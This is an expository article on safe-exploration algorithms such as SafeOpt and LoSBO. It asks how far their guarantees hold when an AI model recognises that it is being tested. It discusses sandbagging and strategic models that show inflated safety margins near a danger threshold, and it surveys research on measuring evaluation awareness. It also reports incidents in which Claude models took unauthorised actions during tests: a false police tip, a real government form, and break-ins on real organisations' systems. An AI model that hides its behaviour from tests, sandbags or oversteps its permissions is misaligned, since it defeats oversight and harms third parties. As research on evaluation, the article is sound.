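# Safe exploration when the AI system being tested may recognise the test

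## How safe exploration works on a fixed function

Safe exploration means learning about an unknown system by running trials on it without crossing a danger threshold. It is needed when a bad trial does real damage, such as when an engineer tunes a drone's flight controller or a doctor looks for the best setting of an electrode implanted near a patient's spine. Since 2015, computer scientists have published a family of algorithms with a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, no trial in the whole run crosses the threshold.

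People who test AI models face a similar task. They want to learn how much access a model can have, or how hard a task it can be given, before its behaviour becomes dangerous, and to stop short of that point. But unlike a drone, which flies the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, an AI model may recognise the test and hold back. How much of the guarantee still holds in that case depends on the assumptions behind it, which are easiest to see in a system that does not react to being measured.

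The tester can set a test condition x. For each x, the system has a true margin s(x), which is its distance from the danger threshold in real use and is negative when the system is dangerous. If the system does not react to the test, the test result is s(x) plus measurement noise. The tester knows at the start that a few values of x are safe. The aim is to find how far x can go before s(x) falls below zero, without ever running a test at an x where s(x) is negative.

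Measurements alone cannot show that an untested point is safe, because a function measured at ten points could drop sharply anywhere between them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that safe exploration is ill-posed unless one assumes something about the structure of the unknown system. The algorithms assume smoothness, meaning that similar test conditions should give similar margins.

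### Gaussian processes and their confidence bounds

The usual way to quantify smoothness is with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function at every input and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. The uncertainty is small near a measured point and grows with distance until it returns to its level before any measurements.

How quickly it widens depends on the kernel, a formula that sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The tester chooses the kernel before seeing any data. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned the controller of a small quadrotor drone. They gave the kernel a length scale of 0.05 because they believed that changing a controller setting by 0.05 to 0.1 leads to very different performance.

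The model's estimate at x is the mean, μ(x), and its standard deviation is σ(x). The confidence interval at x is then μ(x) ± β·σ(x), where β is a multiplier still to be chosen. The lower end, l(x), is a pessimistic estimate of the margin, and the upper end, u(x), is an optimistic one. For example, if the mean at x is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.4, a multiplier of 2 gives an interval from 2.2 to 3.8.

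Everything then hangs on β. A value of 2 looks natural, since a bell curve has about 95 per cent of its mass within two standard deviations. But that figure is for one point at one time, and a safety guarantee needs intervals that are right at every input and in every round together. It also needs them for one fixed, unknown function, so that the only randomness lies in the noise. Multipliers that meet this standard do exist. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the one in most common use, which in slightly simplified notation is

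β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here δ is the probability of failure that the tester accepts, R is a limit on the size of the noise, and γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the function. The tester also has to supply B in advance, an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function. Each kernel defines a space of functions (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space) and a norm for each function in that space, which is a single number that measures how large and how rough the function is. A curve with many sharp bends has a larger norm than a gentle one.

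### SafeOpt, step by step

Safe Bayesian optimisation algorithms use a model of this kind to decide which points are safe to try next. The standard one is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Its original purpose is to find the best option among those that stay above a minimum, such as the most effective stimulation pattern that causes no pain. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to safety limits that are separate from performance, such as a drone's distance from an obstacle.

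A run starts from the safe seed, one or more inputs that the tester already knows are safe. For a drone, this can be an existing controller that flies badly but does not crash. The seed is the first version of the safe set, the inputs that the algorithm has certified as safe so far.

In each round the algorithm updates the Gaussian process with the latest reading and computes l(x) and u(x) for every input. It keeps the overlap of the new interval with all the earlier ones, so the bounds can only tighten.

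The algorithm then tries to enlarge the safe set using the Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast a function can change as its input changes. If the margin at a safe point x is at least l(x), then the margin at another point, a distance d away, is at least l(x) − L·d. When that figure is zero or more, the algorithm adds the other point to the safe set without testing it.

SafeOpt next chooses where to measure. Many points lie so deep inside the safe set that a reading there would certify nothing new. SafeOpt therefore looks for expanders, which are safe points where a reading as high as the optimistic bound u(x) would be enough to certify some point still outside the set. It also keeps a list of points that could turn out to be the best option, which is useful for tuning a drone but hardly matters if the only goal is to find where danger begins. It then picks the point with the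 widest confidence interval from the two lists combined, measures there, and starts the next round.

It is natural to stop once the widest interval on either list is narrower than some accuracy ε. After that, another reading cannot enlarge the safe set by any step that knowing the function to within ε would justify.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tests only safe points and, after a finite number of rounds, finds an option within ε of the best one that any method could reach safely from the seed. The number of rounds rises with the size of the reachable region, and steeply as ε gets smaller. The restriction to reachable options matters because SafeOpt will never get to a second safe region that lies beyond a stretch of dangerous inputs.

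The safety proof is short and depends entirely on the confidence intervals and L being correct. If the intervals hold at every point and in every round, l(x) is a lower bound on the margin, and simple arithmetic with L extends that bound to neighbouring points. The algorithm measures only inside the safe set, so it never measures a dangerous point.

The method has done well on systems that roughly fit its assumptions. Sui and colleagues tried it on recorded muscle responses from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. An ordinary optimisation algorithm without a safety rule soon tried unsafe settings, while SafeOpt very rarely did. Berkenkamp and colleagues let a version of SafeOpt tune their drone over 30 flight experiments. The permitted range included settings certain to crash the drone, but the algorithm tried none that fell below the safety threshold.

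### What the theorem takes for granted

Five assumptions go into the result.

- The function is fixed. Each test condition has one true margin, which stays the same from the first round to the last, whatever tests came before.
- The measurements are honest. Each reading is the true margin plus random noise, and the noise has a limited size and averages zero, given everything that happened earlier in the run.
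- The tester knows how smooth the function is. The kernel suits it, and L and B are true upper limits, in actual numbers, before the first test.
- The safe seed really is safe.
- The inputs form a finite grid. This is mostly a practical nuisance, since grids become unmanageable beyond about three dimensions.

The listed conditions allow an adversary to choose the function, as Berkenkamp and colleagues remark, as long as its norm stays within B. The theorem therefore covers a hostile system whose designer picked the worst function available and then left it unchanged. It does not cover a system that changes its answers in response to earlier tests, because the errors of such a system do not average zero given the history of the run, so the confidence intervals are no longer justified. Researchers have since built versions for functions that change over time, and conformal versions that set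 the width of the intervals from the record of past errors. Each gives up part of the original guarantee.

### A worked example

The expansion of the safe set is easiest to follow without noise, because each test then measures the margin exactly and no Gaussian process is needed. In this example, the true margin is s(x) = 6 − x, so the system becomes dangerous just past x = 6. The tester does not know this. The tester assumes a Lipschitz constant of 2 and starts from the seed x = 1.

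A test at x = 1 shows a margin of 5. If the margin can fall by at most 2 for each unit of x, it needs at least 2.5 units to reach zero, so every condition up to x = 3.5 is safe. The tester then tests x = 3.5, finds a margin of 2.5, and can certify another 1.25 units.

| Test at x | Margin found | Conditions certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| 4.75 | 1.25 | 5.375 |
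| 5.375 | 0.625 | 5.6875 |

Each test halves the distance between the certified limit and the threshold of 6. After ten tests the limit is about 0.005 below the threshold, which it never passes. If the tester could measure each margin only to within 0.2, the rule would subtract 0.2 before each step, and the limit would approach 5.8 instead.

The example also shows that overestimating L slows the tester down, while underestimating it can be dangerous from the first step. The true slope is 1, so an assumed constant of 2 is cautious and makes exploration slower than necessary. With a constant of 4, each test would remove only a quarter of the remaining distance. With exactly 1, the first test would certify everything up to 6. If the tester had guessed 0.8, which is only a little too low, the first test would certify everything up to 7.25, where the true margin is −1.25, and a second test at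 that limit would cause an accident.

For an AI model under test, x can stand for the model's access or the difficulty of its tasks. At the low end, the model might answer questions in a closed environment without tools. Higher values would add longer working time, permission to run programs, then control over real accounts. The margin s(x) would be the distance between a measured score, say on steps towards a cyberattack, and the level the developer regards as dangerous. The seed is a setting in which long experience has shown the model to be harmless. The setting x can also consist of several numbers, like the electrode settings in the rat data, which had four.

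The translation requires a scale on which distances are meaningful, but some kinds of access are binary, such as whether a model is connected to the internet. If the margin can drop sharply when someone grants that access, L has to be large enough to cover the drop. The safe set then expands very slowly, or never includes settings with that access.

### The norm bound in practice

The method as described so far requires the tester to know B and L. In practice, this requirement is its weak point, even for drones and pendulums, which cannot react to a test.

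Fiedler and colleagues reported that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt had replaced the valid multiplier with a rule of thumb, typically a constant β of 2, 3 or 4. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015), an early drone study, used 2. A constant may work well for a given machine, but the theorem no longer applies, and a tester who must avoid every accident cannot use trial and error to find out whether the constant is large enough.

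To see how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements and computed the intervals with β = 2. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 sets gave intervals that failed to contain the function at some point, though this number varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, also with β = 2, and 2,862 runs tested an unsafe point. When they used the valid formula instead, no runs did so with the correct norm of 10, but 1,338 did with a norm bound of 2.5, which is too small, even though they had set δ to allow a failure rate of 1 per cent. A badly chosen kernel also led SafeOpt to test unsafe points, even with the correct norm.

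According to Fiedler and colleagues, engineers cannot derive the right B from what they know about a machine, except in trivial cases. Mathematicians can describe the norm in many equivalent ways, for example as a kind of energy in which a function's rapid oscillations weigh heavily, but none of these descriptions gives a way to calculate B from such knowledge. A very generous guess does not solve the problem either, because it makes the intervals so wide that the algorithm may be unable to certify anything beyond the seed. Without a feel for the norm, nobody can also say what a generous guess would be. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a later summary for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as that safety depends on a numerical norm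 bound.

### Safety from the Lipschitz constant alone

Their fix, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), removes the norm from the safety rule. The tester needs the Lipschitz bound L and a hard limit E on the size of any measurement error. After a reading y, the algorithm certifies as safe every point at a distance d from the measured point for which y − E − L·d is zero or more. This works because the true margin at the measured point is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d over a distance d. Safety is therefore certain, not just probable, provided that L, E and the seed are right.

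LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose where to measure next. If the kernel or multiplier is wrong, the search becomes inefficient but stays safe. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO comes with no proof that the safe set will grow as far as it could. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it gets stuck in some odd cases, although they met none in their experiments.

They compared the methods on 100 random functions with a true norm of 10, with 10,000 runs on each.

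| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a safety violation | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 90.90% |

Final performance measures how close a run came to the best value of the function, on a scale that starts at the safety threshold. The unsafe versions of SafeOpt do better on it than the safe ones, so a tester who judged the settings by this measure alone would tend to prefer the unsafe ones. LoSBO does better than all of them, but it relies on knowledge that a tester of an unknown system does not have, because the experimenters obtained L by examining each function on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent.

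Outside a simulation, L has to come from another source, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest physical knowledge or a highly accurate simulation. Estimating L from test results doesn't work when every violation counts, because the tests used for the estimate would already have to be safe. Physics puts some limit on how fast a drone's performance can change with a controller setting, but it is hard to name anything that would set such a limit for an AI model whose access is widening.

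LoSBO's proof doesn't require measurement errors to be random, which matters more for AI models than for drones. Fiedler and colleagues note that the errors may be lopsided and may vary over time and between inputs, as long as they stay within known limits. The same argument covers errors that someone chooses deliberately. A system that can make its margin look better by at most E therefore cannot lead LoSBO to try an unsafe input, provided that somebody knows E.

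Other researchers think L is the harder of the two quantities to supply and have dropped it instead. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that a wrong Lipschitz constant makes the algorithm either too cautious or unsafe. In their drone experiments, they certified a point whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound there was above the threshold. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) does the same, and chooses each test by how much it would reveal about which untested points are safe. This works without L, but safety again depends entirely on the norm bound.

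### Estimating the norm from data

If nobody can derive B, estimating it from measurements is risky because the estimate can be too low, which is the dangerous direction. Given a finite set of exact readings, one can compute the smallest norm that any function passing through them could have. The true function may have any amount of extra roughness between the readings, so its norm may be far above this figure but never below it.

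In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) tried to find an upper limit on the true norm using simulated functions. Their program generates many random functions that agree with the readings so far, averages their norms and adds a safety allowance. The result is a valid upper limit if the true norm is no larger than the average norm of all such random functions, which the tester has to assume.

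Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, refined the idea and proved that the resulting algorithm is safe. In every round the program generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data, sorts them by norm and takes a value near the top as B. As readings accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate tightens. In a trial with 200 functions of known norm, the estimate was too low for two. On a real pendulum, the algorithm improved the balancing controller over 30 iterations, all of them safe. With the settings used in those experiments, the theorem guarantees, with 99 per cent confidence, a probability of about 89 per cent that a run has no violations.

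The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the simulated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody has access to the distribution real functions come from, so the simulation amounts to a prior belief about the unknown system. They reply that a guessed value of B is also a prior belief, and a cruder one. That seems a fair answer for a drone or a pendulum, but for a system that might have been built to deceive, estimating B this way is a worse choice. SafeOpt's own theorem holds even if an adversary picks the function, provided B is right, while the estimated version covers only functions that resemble the simulated ones. The simulation would tend to miss a function that is smooth wherever the tester has looked and drops sharply elsewhere.

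*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, May 2026) presents a method that avoids the random functions. The method measures the target on finer and finer grids and computes, for each grid, the norm of the smoothest function through the readings. These norms rise towards the true one. For certain common kernels, a theorem gives the form of the curve they follow, so one can fit the curve and find where it levels out. The target has to be somewhat smoother than the kernel alone would require, though the user need not know by how much. The method also needs noise-free readings and safe access to the function across its whole range. That is reasonable in the paper's application, where the function is an existing controller that a faster program is to imitate, but a tester who could safely measure everywhere would not need safe exploration.

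Recent work in the wider field still assumes a known norm. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles many more kinds of measurement noise than SafeOpt, but takes the norm as given. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends safe exploration to systems whose state changes as they act, and also assumes a known B. A September 2026 review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, describes the valid bounds as often conservative and dependent on a correct kernel and a known or estimated norm. It adds that an upper limit for the Lipschitz constant is not trivial to find either.

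## What the guarantee covers when behaviour differs between tests and use

SafeOpt and LoSBO both assume that a test at condition x measures the true margin s(x), with some error. If an AI model behaves differently in tests, each condition also has a shown margin g(x), which is the margin the model displays when tested at x. The gap is g(x) − s(x), which is positive when the model looks safer in tests than it is.

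A model can also behave worse in tests than in use. If it adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the tester wants, people may overestimate its misbehaviour as well as underestimate it, as OpenAI noted in *How we measure alignment* in December 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives figures from a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from the logs of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In the test, the models respected the warnings in 61.3 per cent of the runs where they guessed its purpose correctly, and in 22.8 per cent of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen could match tests to real cases only approximately, and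 only because the models were already in use, whereas safe exploration has to work before a model is in use.

OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. So a test can still rank models correctly even if they behave differently in use. But a danger threshold is a fixed level, and a ranking can't be used to determine which side of it a model is on.

When the margin concerns what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do, the gap can only be zero or positive. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task in a test proves that a model can do it, while failing proves little. Tests therefore put a lower limit on capability but no upper limit, which means the true margin is at most the shown one. Safe exploration needs the opposite, a lower limit on the margin.

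### A theorem about the shown margin

Suppose the model is consistent in tests, so that the same condition always produces the same behaviour, whatever tests came before. Then g is a fixed function, and a tester who runs SafeOpt observes g(x) plus noise. Every assumption of the theorem can hold for g. It can be smooth enough for the tester's values of L and B, the noise can average zero, and g can be positive on the safe seed. If the assumptions do hold, the theorem applies, and with probability at least 1 − δ SafeOpt runs no test where g is negative.

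When the same readings are used to measure s, their error is the gap plus noise, which does not average to zero. The theorem therefore gives no direct information about s. It implies only that s(x) is no lower than minus the gap, which is useful only if the tester knows a limit on the gap. The original guarantee was no wider than this, since Sui and colleagues required only that the sampled function values stay above the threshold.

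Treating "test or real use" as one more part of the condition x would not solve this problem, because the tester can take readings only in the test. The shown and true margins would become values of a single function, and the gap would be the amount by which that function changes between the two settings. A Lipschitz constant for that change would be equivalent to a limit on the gap, and the tester would still need some basis for choosing it.

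### The worked example with false answers

In the earlier example, the true margin was s(x) = 6 − x, and a tester using a Lipschitz constant of 2 approached the threshold at 6 without crossing it. Suppose the tester starts from the same seed and follows the same rule, but the model's margin in tests is g(x) = 9 − x, which is 3 higher than the true margin at every condition.

| Test at x | Shown margin | True margin | Conditions certified up to |
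|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | −1 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | −2 | 8.5 |

The first reading is false but does no harm yet, because the true margin at 5 is still positive. The second reading certifies everything up to 7, which is past the real threshold. At 7 the tester sees a margin of 2 and continues. The certified limit approaches 9, where the true margin is −3. Whatever the slope, exploration approaches the point where the shown margin is zero, and the true margin there is minus the gap between the shown and true margins.

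Choosing a larger L only delays this. With a constant of 4, the certified limit passes 6 after the fourth test instead of the second, and it still approaches 9. The constant of 2 was already valid, because g and s have exactly the same slope.

The false answers could be even smoother. If a model showed a margin of 5 at every condition, the shown margin would have no slope, and each test would certify another 2.5 units without end. So a tester cannot rely on roughness to reveal a false function.

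### Why more readings give no warning

It would be natural to hope that the Gaussian process becomes less certain when the answers are false. It does not, as its formula for the variance at x makes clear:

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here k(x, x) is the variance before any measurement, k(x) lists the covariances between x and the measured points, K holds the covariances among the measured points, λ is the assumed noise variance and I is the identity matrix. This formula depends on where the tester measured but not on the readings, which enter only the formula for the mean. The multiplier β doesn't depend on the readings either. False answers therefore move the centre of the interval but don't change its width.

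In condition 7, the model shows a margin of 2, but the true margin is −1. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the Gaussian process starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. After one reading there, its standard deviation is about 0.5, and the true margin lies about 6 standard deviations below the estimate. After 100 readings, its standard deviation is 0.05 and the true margin lies about 60 standard deviations below, so the tester is ten times as confident in the wrong number.

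In practice the readings can affect the width of the intervals indirectly, because people often tune the settings of the Gaussian process to the data during a run, as Fiedler and colleagues note. This could make things worse if the shown margin is flatter than the true one, since tuning will then tend to produce a model in which the function changes slowly, with narrower intervals at untested points.

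Contradictory readings, such as 2 at condition 7 one day and −1 the next, would be a warning, but a consistent model never produces them.

### Harm during a test and harm from trusting it

A test can cause harm while it runs or later, when someone gives the model more access because the result looked good. Harm during the test depends on how the model behaves in the test, and so on g, which the theorem covers. Harm from trusting the result depends on s. In the worked example, no harm occurs during any test, even the one at condition 7, because the model holds back there. The accident happens when a developer grants that level of access in real use.

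O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives an example of such misplaced trust. If a model hides a dangerous ability, its developer may release it with too few safeguards, restrictions and monitors. A malicious user could then use the undetected ability for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

Harm during tests has already happened. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about cases in which its Claude models had acted on live websites in ways nobody intended. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and came to one about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model sent the Philadelphia police a tip about someone "matching the description", although the page described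 no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. It sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. In another case, a research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the company said the cases had minimal real-world impact. The police department's system had flagged the tip as spam, but the tip was still a false statement to the police, whatever the testers later concluded about the model.

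A negative gap makes this kind of harm more likely. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, it did have internet access, and Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers.

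In September Anthropic reported on simulated versions of that exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model had reasoned that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic concluded that believing a situation is simulated appears to make harmful actions more likely. This belief is probably not the whole explanation, because when researchers edited the original record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. But if a model behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real, tests will overstate how dangerous it is in use, and any test that affects the outside world by mistake will be more dangerous than ordinary use.

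### The realism dilemma

One way to close the gap is to make tests so realistic that the model cannot tell them from real use. If this works from the seed onwards, the shown margin equals the true margin at every condition, and the algorithm stops short of 6, as it did originally.

The danger comes when the model stops recognising the tests partway through. Suppose it recognises the tests at conditions 1 and 5 and shows margins of 8 and 4, but mistakes the test at 7 for real use. Its margin there is then −1, as it would be in real use, and the accident happens during the test. The drop from 4 to −1 over two units is steeper than the assumed constant of 2 allows, so the tester learns that something was wrong with the earlier readings, but only after the accident. If recognition had failed at 5 instead, the reading there would have been 1, the certified limit would have moved to 5.5, and the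 rest of the run would have approached 6 safely. The tester cannot know in advance which of these will happen.

Late failure seems the more likely of the two. Low conditions, such as answering questions in a closed environment, are easy to recognise as tests. Higher ones look real because they involve live websites and real accounts. Experience with an older model is of limited help because, according to OpenAI, a setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial.

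Developers already have to weigh the realism of internet access in tests against its risks, and Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to do so after the July incidents. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that after the October cases the company stopped running some public evaluations, moved others offline and rebuilt others so that their tasks no longer reach live websites. Anthropic also cut off live web access for all internal evaluations. These changes make harm during tests less likely, but they probably also make the tests easier to recognise.

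eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 network access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, though the institute found no resulting harm.

A compromise is to keep the setting realistic and block dangerous actions just before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier also ends the task and alerts a human. The tester learns that the model attempted the action, but not what it would have done next, which OpenAI names as a limitation of blocking safeguards in general.

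### Sandbagging and other reasons for a reassuring score

If a model fails a test of hacking skill, the simplest explanation is that it lacks the skill. In that case it would fail in real use too, and the gap between test and use would be zero.

The tester may also have elicited the model's abilities poorly. Elicitation means prompting, training or otherwise altering a model to bring out the most it can do. Barnett and Thiergart give an example in which nobody had hidden anything. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of memory errors in one benchmark, but with better supporting software it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

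A model may also refuse the task. Refusals are visible, so a tester who reads the answers can tell that the test measured willingness rather than skill, and can repeat it on a version without the safety training. But if the tester counts refusals as failures, the test can understate the model's skill, and any user who gets round the refusal can use the skill that the test missed.

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs worse than it could. A human may have instructed the model to do this, or the model may choose to by itself. Anthropic distinguished between these two cases in its 2026 risk report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model that recognises a test is not necessarily sandbagging, since it can still do its best.

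The algorithm receives the same low score in all these cases. When the gap comes from poor elicitation, better tools shrink it, and experience with similar models gives testers some idea of how large it could be. Sandbagging is different because the model itself influences the size of the gap and may widen it precisely where the tester examines it most closely.

### Five kinds of target

Targets fall into five kinds according to how the readings can change during a run, and how much of a guarantee still holds depends on the kind.

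- A fixed target has one shown margin at each condition, whatever the date and whatever tests came before.
- A drifting target changes over time for reasons unrelated to the testing, for example because its developer keeps updating it.
- An occasionally falsified target is fixed underneath, but some of its readings are false. The corruption budget C limits the total amount of falsification over all rounds.
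- An adversarial target gives whatever responses hurt the tester most. An adaptive adversary picks them after seeing the tester's past choices.
- A strategic target chooses its responses to serve aims of its own, which need not be to hurt the tester. It might want to be released, for instance, or to avoid retraining.

The kinds of target can overlap. The model in the worked example could have strategic reasons for adding 3 to every margin, but SafeOpt's theorem still holds for its readings because they are those of a fixed target. The model would fit the occasionally falsified kind poorly, because a gap of 3 in each of 100 tests uses up a corruption budget of 300. A strategic target could also answer honestly at low conditions, where the truth does it no harm, and start to hold back only near the threshold.

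## Whether AI models recognise tests

A model can deliberately hold back in tests only if it can tell a test from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Researchers measure it by asking the model, searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, or reading its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. The results often disagree, partly because each method misses cases another would catch.

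### Asking the model

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) made the first systematic measurement. It had nine leading models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), the highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model works on a task with tools. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human AUROC as about 0.92.

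Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest. The transcripts differ from those used in 2025, so the difference between the older and newer scores doesn't give a rate of progress.

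The scores also depend on the question. Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, which they chose for their performance on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set can understate another model's score by up to 0.08, so they picked the best questions for each model. On transcripts from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the task, but nearly always did when asked where the transcript came from. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of real work.

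Another distortion comes from the model that wrote the transcript. When six models judged each other's real conversations, all six found Claude Opus 4.5's the least test-like. A model's score may therefore depend on which models' conversations the researchers collected.

A more basic difficulty is that the question itself mentions tests. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, point out that asking about evaluation awareness might produce it. AUROC offers some protection because it depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts. If the question makes every transcript look slightly more like a test, the ranking stays the same. But the question may affect ambiguous conversations more than clear ones, which would change the ranking.

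Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has yet tested. A model that would sandbag on a test of hacking skill could also sandbag on a test of whether it recognises tests.

### Searching the reasoning for statements

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can have a second model read this reasoning and count remarks such as "this looks like a test". The method catches recognition that arises unprompted, and developers generally use it for system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* gives an example from 2025. When an automated auditor tried to get Sonnet 4.5 to agree with its politics, the model replied that it thought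 it was being tested and would prefer honesty about what was happening. It called out the evaluators or refused to answer in about 13 per cent of cases.

A count of such remarks gives a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The count can also fall when recognition rises, or rise when recognition falls. The UK AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's system card.

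| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test spontaneously | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The first row shows recognition more than tripling, but someone who saw only the second row would conclude that it had fallen by about four-fifths. O'Brien cites different figures from the same system card, in which correct identification rose from 72 to 80 per cent. The two accounts differ on the size of the increase, but in both, recognition rose while mentions fell.

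Opus 4.6 may have recognised some of the 45.5 per cent of tests only when the question made it look back, so the comparison doesn't prove that it silently recognised them all while working on them. Still, the fall in spontaneous mentions is no evidence that the newer model is less aware of being tested.

### Reading the activations

If a model neither mentions a test nor answers questions about it honestly, the remaining option is to examine the model's internals. The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer of the model. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum is high for tests and low for real use, or the reverse. This avoids asking the model whether it is being tested, which could itself suggest the idea. But the tester needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for the leading commercial models.

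Nguyen and colleagues built such probes for Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose internals are public. The best reached an AUROC of 0.83, while a rule based only on prompt length scored 0.58. They then ran a probe on four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classified as tests all the prompts in an insider-trading scenario, 94 per cent of those in a sandbagging set, 81 per cent in a role-playing set and only 37 per cent in a set called AI Liar. They suggest that fewer AI Liar prompts were flagged because they are short and describe situations close to real ones.

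*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) compared probes of six open-weight models' internal layers with the models' own statements. At each model's best layer, the probe separated real chats from the questions of an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. A judge model then read 3,000 outputs from each of the six for signs that that model thought it was being tested. It found no such signs in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs, and in 99.8 per cent of one model's.

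The two measures hardly agreed on individual prompts either. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's stayed below 0.19 in every model and at every layer. This is partly because few outputs contain a statement. If only 6 per cent do, even a probe that ranked exactly those outputs highest would show a correlation of about 0.4. But in four of the six models the probe's best correlation was lower than that of a random direction in the activations, so the rarity of statements does not fully explain the disagreement.

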